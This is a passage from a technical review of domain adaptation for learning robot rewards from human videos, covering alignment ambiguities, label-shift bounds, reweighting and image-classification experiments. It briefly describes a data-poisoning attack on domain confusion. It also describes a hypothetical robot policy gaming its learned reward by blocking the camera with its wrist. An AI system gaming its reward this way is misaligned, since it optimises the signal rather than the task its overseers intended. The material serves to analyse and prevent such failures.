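
A drawer moves gradually, so one natural constraint is that neighbouring frames must have similar features. This excludes the shuffles, which make the features jump in the middle of a smooth push, but it doesn't exclude a reversal, because 1 − y changes just as gradually as y.

Distribution matching also allows a fold, in which the gripper's feature rises from 0 to 1 as the drawer goes from open to half shut, then falls back to 0 as it closes. Each feature value then occurs at two drawer positions, but the feature passes through it twice as fast each time, so the overall distribution is still uniform. Because the feature peaks when the drawer is half shut, the gripper would learn to stop there.

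Requiring the feature to be a differentiable function of progress rules out the fold. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) prove in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that y and 1 − y are the only differentiable maps that keep a uniform distribution on [0, 1] uniform. At a smooth turning point the slope would be zero, so too many frames would have nearly the same feature value. The map therefore cannot turn, and its slope must be 1 or −1 throughout, because stretching or squeezing any part of the range would change the density there.

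The ambiguity remains when the data are uneven. If both bodies spend more time near the shut position, a share y² of each body's frames might be at or below progress y. A plain reversal, which sends y to 1 − y, would then no longer align their distributions, but a reversal by rank, which sends y to √(1 − y²), would. This value still falls from 1 to 0 as the drawer closes.

Preserving distances would rule out that distorted reversal but not a plain one, because 1 − y and 1 − y′ are as far apart as y and y′. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) compare two bodies without a shared feature space by matching the distances between states within each body's own space. Their theorem therefore guarantees an optimal policy only up to isometries, which are transformations that preserve distances, including reflections. They report that running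 the method with different random seeds makes it possible to find an optimal policy, but someone then has to know which of the resulting policies does the task.

The direction of time excludes both the reversal and the fold. If the hand's features rise from 0 to 1 during a successful video, the gripper's must also rise during its own successful video. When progress is uniformly distributed for both bodies, the only non-decreasing map that leaves the distribution unchanged is y itself. Methods that align videos by temporal order use this information, but they need videos in which the gripper makes progress. An untrained gripper may open the drawer as often as it closes it, so reversing its videos changes little.

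| Gripper's feature as the drawer closes | Position with the highest reward | Constraint that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pieces of the range in shuffled order | Depends on the order | Smoothness over time |
| Rises to 1 at half shut, then falls to 0 | Half shut | Direction of time, or differentiability |
| Falls from 1 to 0 | Fully open | Direction of time |
| Rises from 0 to 1 | Fully shut | None |

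A matched pair of frames can also rule out a reversal, without any successful gripper video. Someone could shut the drawer by hand, photograph it with both cameras and require the two images to have the same features. Shrestha and colleagues show that a smooth one-dimensional reversal leaves at most one point in place, so a matched pair from any other point rules it out. For the uniform drawer, the unchanged point is half shut, so a pair of frames taken there can't rule out the reversal.

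With more dimensions, one pair is enough only under further conditions. Their theorem assumes that each input coordinate influences a limited set of output coordinates, in a pattern that distinguishes it from the others. In a two-dimensional simulation without a pair, their network matched the distributions but had a translation error of 0.83. One pair reduced the error to 0.17. They used ten pairs to translate outlines into photographs of rotated shoes, because real images satisfy the assumptions only approximately and training does not find the exact optimum. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes known pairs as an alternative when bodies or sensors are too different for direct comparison. Another option is to match several subsets of the data separately. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) cites a proof that two such conditional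 distributions can suffice, although every sample then needs a label for its subset.

### When one method succeeds, fails or does either

The lower bound based on label shares is zero for the reversed drawer. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, prove one that is not. For features z, let f_S(z) be the share of source frames with those features that are done, and f_T(z) the same share for the target. Let m be the average difference between f_S and f_T, taken over source features or over target features, whichever is larger. Then

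ε_T(h) ≥ m − ε_S(h) − D₁

where D₁ is twice the total-variation distance between the feature distributions.

Averaged over target features, the difference between f_S and f_T is at most the target error, which is the difference between h and f_T, plus the difference between h and f_S. This second difference would be the source error if it were averaged over source features, and changing the average adds at most D₁. The same proof works for the difference between f_S and f_T averaged over source features.

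Training lowers the two terms that the bound subtracts, the source error and D₁. When both reach zero, the target error is at least m. Mehra and colleagues combine this with a matching upper bound to show that the target error equals m. For the reversed drawer with yes/no labels, m is 1. Computing m, like computing λ, requires target labels.

Mehra and colleagues analyse a method that projects points in a plane onto a line, choosing the line to lower source error and improve alignment between the domains. Each domain has two equally common classes, whose points are scattered around different centres. Their appendix reports the target errors.

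| Case | Source centres, positive and negative | Target centres, positive and negative | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Below 0.001 |
| Unfavourable | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1, −1) and (1, 1) | Above 0.99 |
| Ambiguous | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | Below 0.001 or about 0.33 |

The method has no target labels, so it receives the same data in the favourable and unfavourable cases. It therefore chooses the vertical direction both times, which is right only in the favourable case. Any predictor's error under one set of target labels and its error under the opposite set add up to 1, so no algorithm can succeed in both cases without some assumption or information beyond the data.

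In the ambiguous case, the vertical direction separates the source classes best, but alignment favours a diagonal. Tilting the direction left matches positive with positive, and tilting it right matches positive with negative. The two solutions have equal training losses, and the optimisation reached each about equally often from random starting points.

### Whether trained networks find such maps

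Some evidence suggests that shuffled and reversed encoders are too contrived for gradient descent to find. Mehra and colleagues tested the standard transfer from MNIST's handwritten digits to those of USPS, another digit collection. Accuracy was 87.1 per cent without adaptation and 92.2 per cent with domain confusion. Plots of the features showed matching digits from the two collections close together.

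Initialisation probably helps, because a network that already classifies most target images correctly needs only small changes to align the right classes, but would need large ones to swap them. A drawer encoder initialised with features from a network trained on many other images might have the same advantage. But if its first predictions for the gripper are unrelated to progress, or fall as the task advances, small changes could just as easily lead to the wrong alignment.

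Architecture can also favour some maps over others. *One-Sided Unsupervised Domain Mapping* (2017) finds that a fixed spatial transformation accounts for much of a learned mapping between two kinds of image. A preference for keeping things in the same place helps when the drawer moves in the same direction in both videos, but it favours the reversed map when the cameras are on opposite sides of the desk. Preferring the simpler map is no safer. In the interval example, the wrong encoder only shifts each domain along the line, while a correct one would have to flip one of them.

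Ordinary training can settle on a wrong correspondence without anyone designing it to. Shrestha and colleagues tested several image-translation methods on turning handwritten digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees. Methods that relied on matching distributions often produced convincing rotated images of the wrong digit. CycleGAN, a widely used method, had a translation error of 0.60, compared with 0.20 for their own method with one matched pair. These networks translate whole images and have no progress labels, so the result does not show how often a reward encoder would fail.

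Mehra and colleagues also tested how easily they could push domain confusion towards the wrong classes. They added USPS images to the labelled MNIST data and labelled each one as the next digit up. When the added images amounted to 2 per cent of the USPS data, accuracy fell from 92.2 to 63.5 per cent, and at 10 per cent it fell to 1.0 per cent. When they gave the same false labels to MNIST images instead, accuracy was 93.4 per cent. Some of the drop may not be due to alignment, because the false labels were the only labels on USPS images and an ordinary classifier could have learned them too.

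Pretraining reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In a test on photographs of office objects, the networks started from features learned on ImageNet, a large image collection. The same attack still lowered the accuracy of domain confusion from 84.1 to 59.8 per cent on transfer from Amazon product pictures to digital camera photographs, and from 64.7 to 17.6 per cent in the opposite direction.

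## What conditional invariance would require

In the reversed drawer example, a drawer the gripper has nearly shut gets the same features as one the hand has barely moved. Marginal alignment does not detect this because it pools frames from every stage of the task before comparing the two bodies. Comparing them at each level of progress would reveal the reversal.

### Two ways to condition on progress

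Let Z be a frame's features and Y its progress. An encoder has class-conditional invariance if frames at the same level of progress have the same feature distribution in both domains:

P_S(Z | Y = y) = P_T(Z | Y = y) for every level y

It has predictive invariance if the same features imply the same progress, or the same probabilities of progress, in both domains:

P_S(Y | Z = z) = P_T(Y | Z = z) for every feature vector z that occurs in both

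A progress predictor needs the second property, because it works from features to progress. Bayes' rule shows how the two are related. For yes/no progress, with p for the share of frames that are done,

P(done | z) / P(not done | z) = [P(z | done) / P(z | not done)] × [p / (1 − p)]

Class-conditional invariance makes the likelihood ratio, p(features | done) / p(features | not done), equal for the two bodies, but label shift makes the prior odds, P(done) / P(not done), differ. If 50 per cent of hand frames and 10 per cent of gripper frames show the task done, the prior odds are 1 for the hand and 1/9 for the gripper.

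Suppose something partly hides the drawer front, and the resulting features are three times as common among done frames as among the rest. The odds that such a frame is done are 3 to 1 (75 per cent) for the hand and 3 to 9 (25 per cent) for the gripper. A predictor trained on the hand will label such frames "done", which is right for three in four of them from the hand and one in four from the gripper.

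Under label shift, an encoder can have both kinds of invariance only if the first bracket is always zero or infinite, which means that its features determine progress.

Class-conditional invariance does not make an encoder useful. Tachet des Combes and colleagues note that a perfect labelling function and any constant encoder both have it.

Class-conditional invariance also conflicts with marginal alignment. If an encoder has both, then for every z

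(p_S − p_T) × (P(z | done) − P(z | not done)) = 0

When the shares differ, the second factor must be zero, so the features carry no information about whether the drawer is shut. If a useful encoder with class-conditional invariance is then trained until the domain classifier does no better than chance, it will lose either the invariance or the information.

### What the features mean in each domain

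The upper bound of Ben-David and colleagues includes λ, the best achievable joint error. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that replaces λ with the disagreement between two labelling functions. With f_S(z) and f_T(z) again the shares of source and target frames with features z that are done,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(Z_S, Z_T) + min( E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| )

Here d is the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors, between the probabilities that the two domains assign to the region where the pair disagrees. The last term is the average gap between the labelling functions, taken over source features or target features, whichever average is smaller. The average over source features is the error rate of the gripper's labelling rule on the hand's frames.

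Predictive invariance makes the last term zero, but for the reversed drawer that term is 1. Under label shift, the three terms can't all be zero, because the target error would then also be zero, and the lower bound on joint error rules that out.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, replace the inequality with an equation. They take the best predictor for the source features and measure its cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Their proof uses an imaginary domain in which features occur as often as they do for the gripper but mean what they mean for the hand. Moving from the hand to this domain changes only the frequencies of the features, and moving from there to the gripper changes only their meaning. Hence

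target loss = source loss + effect of changed frequencies + effect of changed meaning

Domain confusion reduces the second term, which comes from differences in how often features occur, but does not address the third. Invariant risk minimisation addresses only the third, by training an encoder so that one predictor is optimal in every training domain. This amounts to predictive invariance across those domains. The frequency term is at most the total-variation distance between the feature distributions times the greatest uncertainty about progress that any source feature leaves. If the hand's features determine progress, that uncertainty is zero and differences in frequency add no error.

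Invariant risk minimisation needs progress labels in several training domains. For the drawer, these domains could be videos of bare hands, gloved hands and hands holding a tool. Unlabelled gripper videos can't be a training domain, and a feature that indicates the same progress for all three kinds of hand may indicate different progress for a gripper. Wu, Guo and colleagues include a separate term for this risk in their bound for several sources. If the three sets of videos differ in their share of done frames, the method penalises the partly hidden drawer's features even when they have the same distribution in all three sets at each level of progress.

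Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* that, with one labelled source and an unlabelled target, often only the marginal distribution can be aligned. They show that, under certain assumptions, the mismatch between the domains' labels given the features is no greater than the mismatch given the raw inputs. That result does not apply here, because their setting assumes that the same inputs can occur in both domains, and no frame from the hand videos could have come from the gripper's camera.

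### A guarantee that survives label shift

Class-conditional invariance limits the target error even when progress distributions differ. Let e(y) be the predictor's error rate among frames at progress level y. The predictor sees only features, and their distribution at level y is the same for both bodies, so e(y) is too. Write p_S(y) and p_T(y) for the frequencies of level y and w(y) for p_T(y)/p_S(y). Then

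ε_T = Σ p_T(y) e(y) = Σ w(y) p_S(y) e(y) ≤ (largest w) × ε_S

If 50 per cent of hand frames and 10 per cent of gripper frames are "done", w is 0.2 for "done" and 1.8 for "not done". A source error of 5 per cent then means a target error between 1 and 9 per cent. It is 1 per cent if every mistake on the hand videos is on a shut drawer, and 9 per cent if every mistake is on a drawer that isn't shut.

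The guarantee weakens when the gripper pauses at a point where the hand does not. In the drawer timings given earlier, the gripper pauses for four of its ten seconds with the drawer half shut. The band of progress from 0.45 to 0.55 accounts for 5 per cent of the hand's video and 42 per cent of the gripper's. The ratio is 8.4, so a source error of 5 per cent allows a target error of 42 per cent. A predictor that fails only in this band could still have high average accuracy on the hand.

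Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore use the highest error rate at any one level, which they call the balanced error rate. Under class-conditional invariance, they prove that the joint error is at most twice this rate. Engineers can measure it from the hand videos alone. A second theorem allows for imperfect invariance. For yes/no progress, the gap between source and target error is at most

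(|difference in "done" shares| + |difference in "not done" shares|) × balanced error rate + 2Δ

where Δ is the largest difference between the bodies in how often the predictor confuses one level with the other. In the example the first bracket is 0.8. A balanced error rate of 10 per cent and a Δ of 3 per cent allow a gap of 14 percentage points.

For reward learning, a simpler consequence may matter more. Any reward computed from the features has the same average at each level of progress for both bodies:

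E_T[r(Z) | Y = y] = E_S[r(Z) | Y = y]

Under conditional invariance, if the average reward rises as the hand shuts the drawer, it also rises as the gripper shuts it. This is true whether the reward comes from the distance to a goal point or from a progress predictor, and it doesn't depend on how often each level of progress occurs.

### Estimating the progress distribution without labels

Ordinary label shift assumes that raw images at the same progress level have the same distribution in both domains, which is plainly false when one domain shows hands and the other shows grippers. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead require the features to meet this condition and call it generalized label shift, which is the same as the class-conditional invariance defined above.

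If it holds, the gripper's features have the same distribution as a reweighted set of hand features:

P_T(z) = Σ w(y) P_S(z, y), summed over levels y

This suggests weighting the hand frames when training the domain classifier in domain confusion. Each hand frame that shows the task done would count 0.2 times, and each other hand frame 1.8 times. Done frames would then make up 10 per cent of the weighted hand data, as they do of the gripper data, so matching the two would no longer force errors.

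The weights depend on the gripper's unknown progress distribution, but a progress classifier's predictions can reveal it. Suppose the classifier is right on 90 per cent of frames at each level. In the hand videos, 45 per cent of all frames are done and classified as done, while 5 per cent are not done but classified as done. If class-conditional invariance holds, the classifier is also 90 per cent accurate at each level for the gripper. It therefore answers "done" on 0.9 × 10 per cent plus 0.1 × 90 per cent of gripper frames, which is 18 per cent. An engineer can observe that figure without labels and solve

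0.45 w(done) + 0.05 w(not done) = 0.18

0.05 w(done) + 0.45 w(not done) = 0.82

Subtracting the second equation from nine times the first gives 4 w(done) = 0.8, so w(done) is 0.2 and w(not done) is 1.8. Multiplying 0.2 by the hand's 50 per cent recovers the true share, 10 per cent. In matrix form the solution is w = C⁻¹μ, where C is the classifier's confusion matrix on the source and μ lists the share of each prediction on the target.

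A weak classifier makes the estimated share more sensitive to small errors. An error of one percentage point in the observed 18 per cent moves the estimate by 1.25 points if the classifier is 90 per cent accurate, and by 10 points if it is 55 per cent accurate. Tachet des Combes and colleagues avoid inverting the matrix by looking for the non-negative weights that best fit the equations. After each pass through the data, they re-estimate the weights, average them with the previous ones and continue training.

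The estimate is valid only if class-conditional invariance holds. If the encoder reversed the gripper's progress, the same classifier would label only 10 per cent of gripper frames correctly and would label 82 per cent of them "done". The equations would then give weights of 1.8 and 0.2, and an estimated done share of 90 per cent. These weights are plausible, so the engineer could not detect the error from the calculation.

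Repeating the estimate may not correct it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that once the source error is zero and the reweighted features match, the procedure returns whatever weights it last used. Training starts with both weights at 1. If the features match perfectly while the weights are still 1, the predictor labels half of the gripper's frames "done", and the next estimate is 1 again. Their algorithm updates the weights during training, before the features have settled, and the image-classification experiments in the next section measure how much that helps.

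Even the true weights don't guarantee class-conditional invariance. An encoder could give all the gripper's shut drawers the features of open ones, and an equal number of its open drawers the features of shut ones. The reweighted distributions would still match and the error would be only 20 per cent, but every "done" prediction for the gripper would be wrong.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the feature space divides into regions, each holding all the frames of one progress level from both domains. Under that assumption, the gripper's frames of shut drawers are already in the same region as the hand's. They also bound the violation of class-conditional invariance in terms of source error, target error and the remaining mismatch, but the engineers don't know the target error.

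### Requiring coverage instead of equality

Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, avoid estimating weights. They require only that no feature vector be much more common in the target than in the source:

P_T(z) / P_S(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z

Setting β to zero gives marginal alignment. A larger β lets the gripper's frames concentrate in some parts of the hand's feature distribution and avoid others. In the running example, a perfect predictor needs 90 per cent of gripper frames in a region that holds half of the hand's. The gripper's share is 1.8 times the hand's, so β must be at least 0.8. With β at 0.4, the region could hold at most 70 per cent of gripper frames, and the predictor would misclassify at least 20 per cent of all gripper frames.

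Nguyen and colleagues also treat the domains unequally. They penalise KL(Z_T‖Z_S), which becomes very large when gripper features fall where there are almost no hand features. The penalty is still zero only when the two distributions are equal. In the running example, an encoder that perfectly separates done from not done in both domains would incur a penalty of at least 0.53 bits, which pushes it towards marginal alignment.

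Relaxed alignment allows more correct encoders, but also more wrong ones. If the predictor makes no mistakes on the hand videos and the encoder is flexible enough, the possible error on the gripper is as follows:

| Condition on the features | Lowest gripper error | Highest gripper error |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal alignment | 40% | 60% |
| Relaxed alignment, β = 0.8 | 0% | 100% |
| Alignment with the true weights | 0% | 20% |
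| Class-conditional invariance | 0% | 0% |

The 100 per cent comes from swapping the two classes. All the gripper's open drawers get the features of shut ones, which raises the ratio there to exactly 1.8, and its shut drawers get the features of open ones. Wu, Winston and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it affects every domain-adversarial method they know of.

To solve this, they assume that the raw target inputs form connected clusters, each with a single label, and that each cluster overlaps the source inputs. If source features of different classes are well separated and the encoder is continuous, the encoder cannot split a cluster between classes. The part of a cluster that overlaps the source therefore determines the label of the whole cluster. In their example, the source has small and medium cats and dogs, and the target has medium and large ones.

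The drawer example violates both parts of the assumption. No gripper frame looks like a hand frame, so the two sets of frames have no overlap to start from. The gripper frames of open and shut drawers don't form separate clusters, because a video of the drawer closing connects them through a series of frames, each nearly identical to the one before.

### Support overlap and discarded information

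All these methods require support overlap, meaning that every kind of state in the target data also occurs in the source data. The weight p_T(y)/p_S(y) is undefined if the hand videos contain no frames at level y. If every hand video starts with the drawer half open and the gripper pulls the drawer out further than any hand does, reweighting the hand frames cannot represent the result.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, allow for partial overlap. They assume that the same input has the same label probabilities in both domains and prove that

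ε_T ≤ weighted source error + M × lack of support + η

The first term weights source errors by the ratio of target to source feature density, wherever the source density exceeds a threshold. M is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for an error rate. The lack of support is the share of target frames minus the share of source frames in regions where the source density does not exceed that threshold and the target density is at least as high as the source density. If 15 per cent of the gripper's frames show a drawer jammed at an angle, and their features never occur in the hand videos, the bound on the error rate rises by 15 percentage points.

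An encoder can eliminate the lack-of-support term by giving the jammed drawer the same features as a drawer that is closing normally. Any resulting error then counts toward the last term, η, which measures how much more the encoder's loss of information hurts the target than the source. Engineers can't estimate η as they could the lack of support, because η depends on target labels.

Johansson and colleagues give an example in which the failure comes entirely from lost information. Each input has two numbers between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when the second is positive. The two numbers always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. An encoder that keeps only one number, whichever it is, aligns the domains perfectly and allows zero source error. But the source predictor is right about every target input if the encoder keeps the second number, and wrong about every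 one if it keeps the first.

In the drawer example, the first number could be the sideways position of the hand or gripper, and the second could be positive when the drawer is more than half shut. The raw images have the same meaning in both domains because one rule gives the drawer's state correctly for both bodies. Predictive invariance fails only after the encoder discards the information about the drawer and keeps the sideways position.

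If the encoder is invertible, meaning that the input can be reconstructed exactly from the features, η is zero. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that encouraging an encoder to be nearly invertible reduces η, which would justify training it to reconstruct its inputs. But an invertible encoder also preserves every difference between skin and metal, so it can't create overlap that the raw images lack. To create overlap, the encoder must discard information about the body while keeping information about progress, and unlabelled gripper frames don't show whether it has kept the information about progress.

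### A target that changes during training

The correct weights change as the gripper learns, and outdated weights can be worse than none. Once the drawer is shut in 90 per cent of the gripper's frames, the correct weights are 1.8 for "done" and 0.2 for "not done", the reverse of the original values. If engineers realign the features with the old weights, the predictor will label 10 per cent of the gripper's frames "done", and the joint error will be at least 0.80. Without any weights, it would be at least 0.40.

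Engineers could freeze the encoder once it has class-conditional invariance, because the weights used for alignment are no longer needed. They could also re-estimate those weights from new predictions, which takes little computation. Both options require the gripper's features at each progress level to keep the distribution they had during alignment, but training creates an incentive to change it.

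Suppose the reward for a half-shut drawer is usually 0.5 but rises to 0.9 when the gripper's wrist blocks the camera. If this happens in 2 per cent of the half-shut frames, it barely changes their average reward, and the reward might well pass a test for class-conditional invariance. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on this reward will block the camera more often. The average then moves towards 0.9 while the drawer stays half shut, so equal averages on old data are not enough to make the reward safe to optimise.

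### Sources of the missing information

Something beyond the two sets of features has to establish which states match. The options differ mainly in what they require from the gripper.

| Added information | What it can establish | What can remain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels for some gripper frames | Error at each labelled level | Rare levels, and states that a later policy reaches |
| Matched pairs of states | That two particular states correspond | Maps that leave those pairs in place |
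| Shared actions | That states respond alike to the same action | Progress, where the bodies need different actions |
| Time order in successful videos | Which way progress runs | The spacing of progress, especially around pauses |
| Structural assumptions | That a map preserves dynamics or distances | Symmetries of the task |

Labelling frames is the most direct option because it tests the condition itself, but random sampling provides few examples of rare progress levels. Among 200 random gripper frames, about 20 would show a shut drawer. If the predictor is wrong on 10 per cent of shut drawers, an estimate of that error rate from 20 frames has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Staging shut drawers deliberately would work better, although staged frames may differ from those recorded while the gripper is learning.

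Structural assumptions are attractive because they could remove the need for progress labels and matched states. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, work out when two decision processes are alignable. A decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for the next state, a starting distribution and a reward. They define a reduction from the gripper's process to the hand's as a map of states together with a map of actions, which must satisfy three conditions:

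1. If a mapped state and action are optimal for the hand, the original state and action are optimal for the gripper.
2. Every state and action that is optimal for the hand has a counterpart for the gripper.
3. Where the hand's action is optimal, acting and then mapping the new state gives the same result as mapping the state and then acting.

Two processes are alignable if a reduction exists in either direction. Given a reduction from gripper to hand, a gripper policy can translate the gripper's current state into a hand state, look up the hand policy's action and translate that action back. Kim and colleagues prove that this gripper policy is optimal if the hand policy is.

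The maps are learned from unpaired demonstrations of several other tasks by both bodies. Training matches the distribution of whole transitions (state, action and next state) and also rewards the translated policy for performing well in the gripper's domain. If an optimal hand policy covers all the relevant states and the action map is one-to-one, every exact solution is a reduction. Distribution matching has a guarantee here that marginal alignment lacks, because transitions show the effects of actions and the gripper's performance on the other tasks provides information about success.

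There may still be many reductions. Suppose the hand and the gripper both demonstrate shutting two identical drawers, in either order. A map that swaps left and right preserves the dynamics and the optimal behaviour. With that map, if the hand then demonstrates shutting only the left drawer, the gripper will shut the right one. Adding an alignment task that involves just one drawer rules out the swap. Kim and colleagues say more generally that adding alignment tasks tends to leave fewer maps that fit all of them.

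Some pairs have no reduction, because a robot cannot imitate a task that requires joints it lacks. A human's extra degrees of freedom do no harm if the task doesn't need them. The drawer example shows a different limit. When the drawer is half shut, the hand's best action is to push, but the gripper must first reposition its arm. Matching states by drawer position therefore violates the first condition. A map can be right for measuring progress and still be unsuitable for transferring a policy.

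Fickinger and colleagues object that needing demonstrations on other tasks rules out an expert never seen before or a new robot. Their method, which matches distances within each body's own space, uses one demonstration from the expert and none from the learner. The measure of fit is the Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

GW² = min over u of Σ | d_E(x, x′) − d_A(y, y′) |² u(x, y) u(x′, y′)

Here x and x′ are state-action pairs from the hand, y and y′ are those from the gripper, and u specifies how much of each hand pair to match with each gripper pair. The learner's reward is higher when its pairwise distances fit the expert's. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* recommends this kind of comparison when a direct distance between the two bodies' observations would mostly reflect irrelevant differences.

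Suppose both bodies start with the drawer half shut. The hand closes it, moving through positions 0.5, 0.6 and 1, and the gripper opens it, moving through 0.5, 0.4 and 0. The pairwise distances between positions are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for both. If the actions are mirror images too, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is zero, and the gripper gets the highest possible reward for opening the drawer.

The optimality theorem leaves such reflections unresolved, even though it makes strong assumptions. It requires distance-preserving maps between the two bodies' states and actions, and these maps must also preserve rewards, dynamics and starting states.

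## Image-classification experiments with unequal label proportions

Image classification is the cleanest test of the lower bound on joint error. Every image in both domains has a label, so researchers can hide the target labels during training and use them afterwards to measure the target error. They can also set the label proportions by deleting images of chosen classes. Neither is easy with robot videos, because someone has to grade the progress in each frame and the robot's behaviour determines how often each level of progress occurs.

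The experiments date from 2019 to 2023, so alignment may reduce a newer pretrained encoder's accuracy by a different amount.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues trained networks on one collection of digits and tested them on another, using MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They reduced every image to 16 by 16 grey pixels and used domain confusion to train a small network with two convolutional layers. In the four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target rose in fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually declined. Accuracy on the source training images kept rising, so someone without target labels would have seen no reason to stop training.

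This pattern fits the theorem. Early in training, alignment helps by removing differences in style between the collections. Later, it can bring the overall distributions closer only by giving some target digits the features of the wrong class. But the collections also differed in ways other than label proportions, and mismatched classes or unstable adversarial training could produce a similar curve. The label proportions in MNIST and USPS are also fairly close. Tachet des Combes and colleagues report a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.0066 between them, which gives a lower bound on the joint error of less than 0.5%. The total-variation bound could account for more of the decline, but it doesn't rule out the other causes.

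Zhao and colleagues therefore made the proportions more unequal. In one test, they deleted 70 per cent of the MNIST images of digits 0 to 4 and transferred to the full USPS collection. In another, they used only zeros and ones and deleted 70 per cent of the MNIST zeros. If the two digits were equally common to begin with, zeros made up 23 per cent of the remaining source images and half of the target, so perfect alignment would force a joint error of at least 27 per cent. The decline was more pronounced in both tests and much larger than the variation across five runs. However, these tests also used more powerful networks, so the comparison with the original curves reflects changes in both the network and the label proportions.

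### Changing only the proportions

Tachet des Combes and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause by training the same networks twice for each dataset, once on the full source and once after deleting 70 per cent of the source images in the first half of the classes. They left the target unchanged. For transfer from MNIST to USPS, the deletions raised the divergence between the source and target label proportions about tenfold, to 0.065.

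Besides the digits, the experiments used VisDA (computer-rendered objects to photographs, 12 classes), Office-31 (office objects, 31 classes) and Office-Home (objects in four styles of image, 65 classes). The table gives average target accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show results for domain confusion with reweighted source images, using either weights estimated without target labels or the true weights.

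| Dataset | No adaptation, full source | No adaptation, reduced source | Domain confusion, full source | Domain confusion, reduced source | Estimated weights, reduced source | True weights, reduced source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2 | 75.7 | 93.2 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA | 48.4 | 49.0 | 61.9 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-31 | 77.8 | 75.7 | 82.7 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Office-Home | 56.4 | 51.3 | 59.6 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

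Deleting images reduced accuracy by 6.6 to 9.9 points with domain confusion. Having fewer images to learn from can harm any network, but without adaptation the largest loss was 5.1 points, and accuracy on VisDA rose slightly. With the imbalance, domain confusion was only about half a point more accurate than no adaptation on the two office datasets. Reweighting with estimated weights recovered roughly three quarters or more of the accuracy lost with domain confusion on every dataset.

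The reweighted algorithm changes both the domain loss and the classification loss, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested each change separately. On the reduced digits, using the true weights, changing only the classification loss raised accuracy from 83.2 to 84.5 per cent, while changing only the domain loss raised it to 94.4 per cent. Nearly all the gain came from aligning the target with a source of the right proportions, which is strong evidence that the wrong proportions caused most of the damage.

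They then generated 100 transfer tasks between MNIST and USPS by keeping a random fraction of each class in one of the two datasets. Reweighting improved domain confusion in all 100, by 6.6 points on average, and it helped more when the label proportions differed more.

Giving the domain classifier the predictor's outputs as well as the features made alignment less sensitive to label imbalance, but did not eliminate the sensitivity. On the digits, this variant's accuracy fell from 95.7 to 88.2 per cent with the reduced source, and reweighting raised it to 93.2 per cent. Combining predictions with features encourages the network to align each class with its counterpart when the label proportions match, but if they differ, the network can fool the domain classifier only by mislabelling some images.

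All these figures are the best test accuracy reached during training. On the reduced digits, accuracy with ordinary domain confusion fell after a few passes through the data, while accuracy with the reweighted versions kept rising. The table therefore understates how much ordinary domain confusion hurts accuracy when training runs to the end. A robot engineer without progress labels for the gripper could not pick the best point to stop training.

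### Which digits the network gets wrong

Results for individual digits show how alignment causes the errors. The following accuracies, in per cent, are for transfer to MNIST from the reduced USPS collection, in which digits 0 to 4 are rare.

| Digit | No adaptation | Domain confusion | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5 | 70.8 | 97.7 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 68.5 | 63.3 | 87.7 | 95.7 |
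| 4 | 97.2 | 78.2 | 96.9 | 96.8 |
| 7 | 73.5 | 94.1 | 82.1 | 92.7 |
| 9 | 17.6 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 94.1 |
| All ten | 74.5 | 86.7 | 94.4 | 96.8 |

Domain confusion raised average accuracy by 12 points but lowered accuracy on the 4s by 19. The resulting model classified 18 per cent of the 4s as 9s, 26 per cent of the 3s as 5s and 16 per cent of the 1s as 8s. In each case, a digit that was rare in the source took on the features of a common one.

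If the ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, the true weights imply that digits 0 to 4 make up half of MNIST but 29 per cent of the reduced USPS collection, the source. The network without adaptation classified about 57 per cent of MNIST images as one of these five digits. With domain confusion, the share fell to 41 per cent, which is below the correct half and closer to the source's share. With estimated weights, it was 49 per cent.

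Perfect alignment would have forced a joint error of at least 21 per cent, the gap between the two shares. The measured target error was 13 per cent, so alignment was incomplete unless the network also made many mistakes on its training digits. The lower bound applies to the perfect alignment that training aims for, but accuracy can suffer well before the features match exactly.

Reweighting can also fail. The estimated weight for the digit 7 was 0.55 instead of 0.70, and the network classified 11 per cent of the 7s as 9s. More generally, Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that classes with poorly estimated weights tended to have more errors. They don't claim to fully understand how the weights change during training.

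### Relaxed alignment and a larger benchmark

Relaxed alignment replaces the class weights with a single limit, 1 + β, on the ratio of target to source feature frequency. Wu and colleagues proposed it and tested it on synthetic and real data. It improved target accuracy when label proportions differed and otherwise performed about as well as exact alignment.

Choosing β still requires a rough idea of how far the label proportions differ. If β is larger than necessary, target images can concentrate where the source classifier is weak, which can raise the error on target images by as much as β times the source error. With a β of 0.5 and a source error of 4 per cent, the increase could be as much as 2 percentage points.

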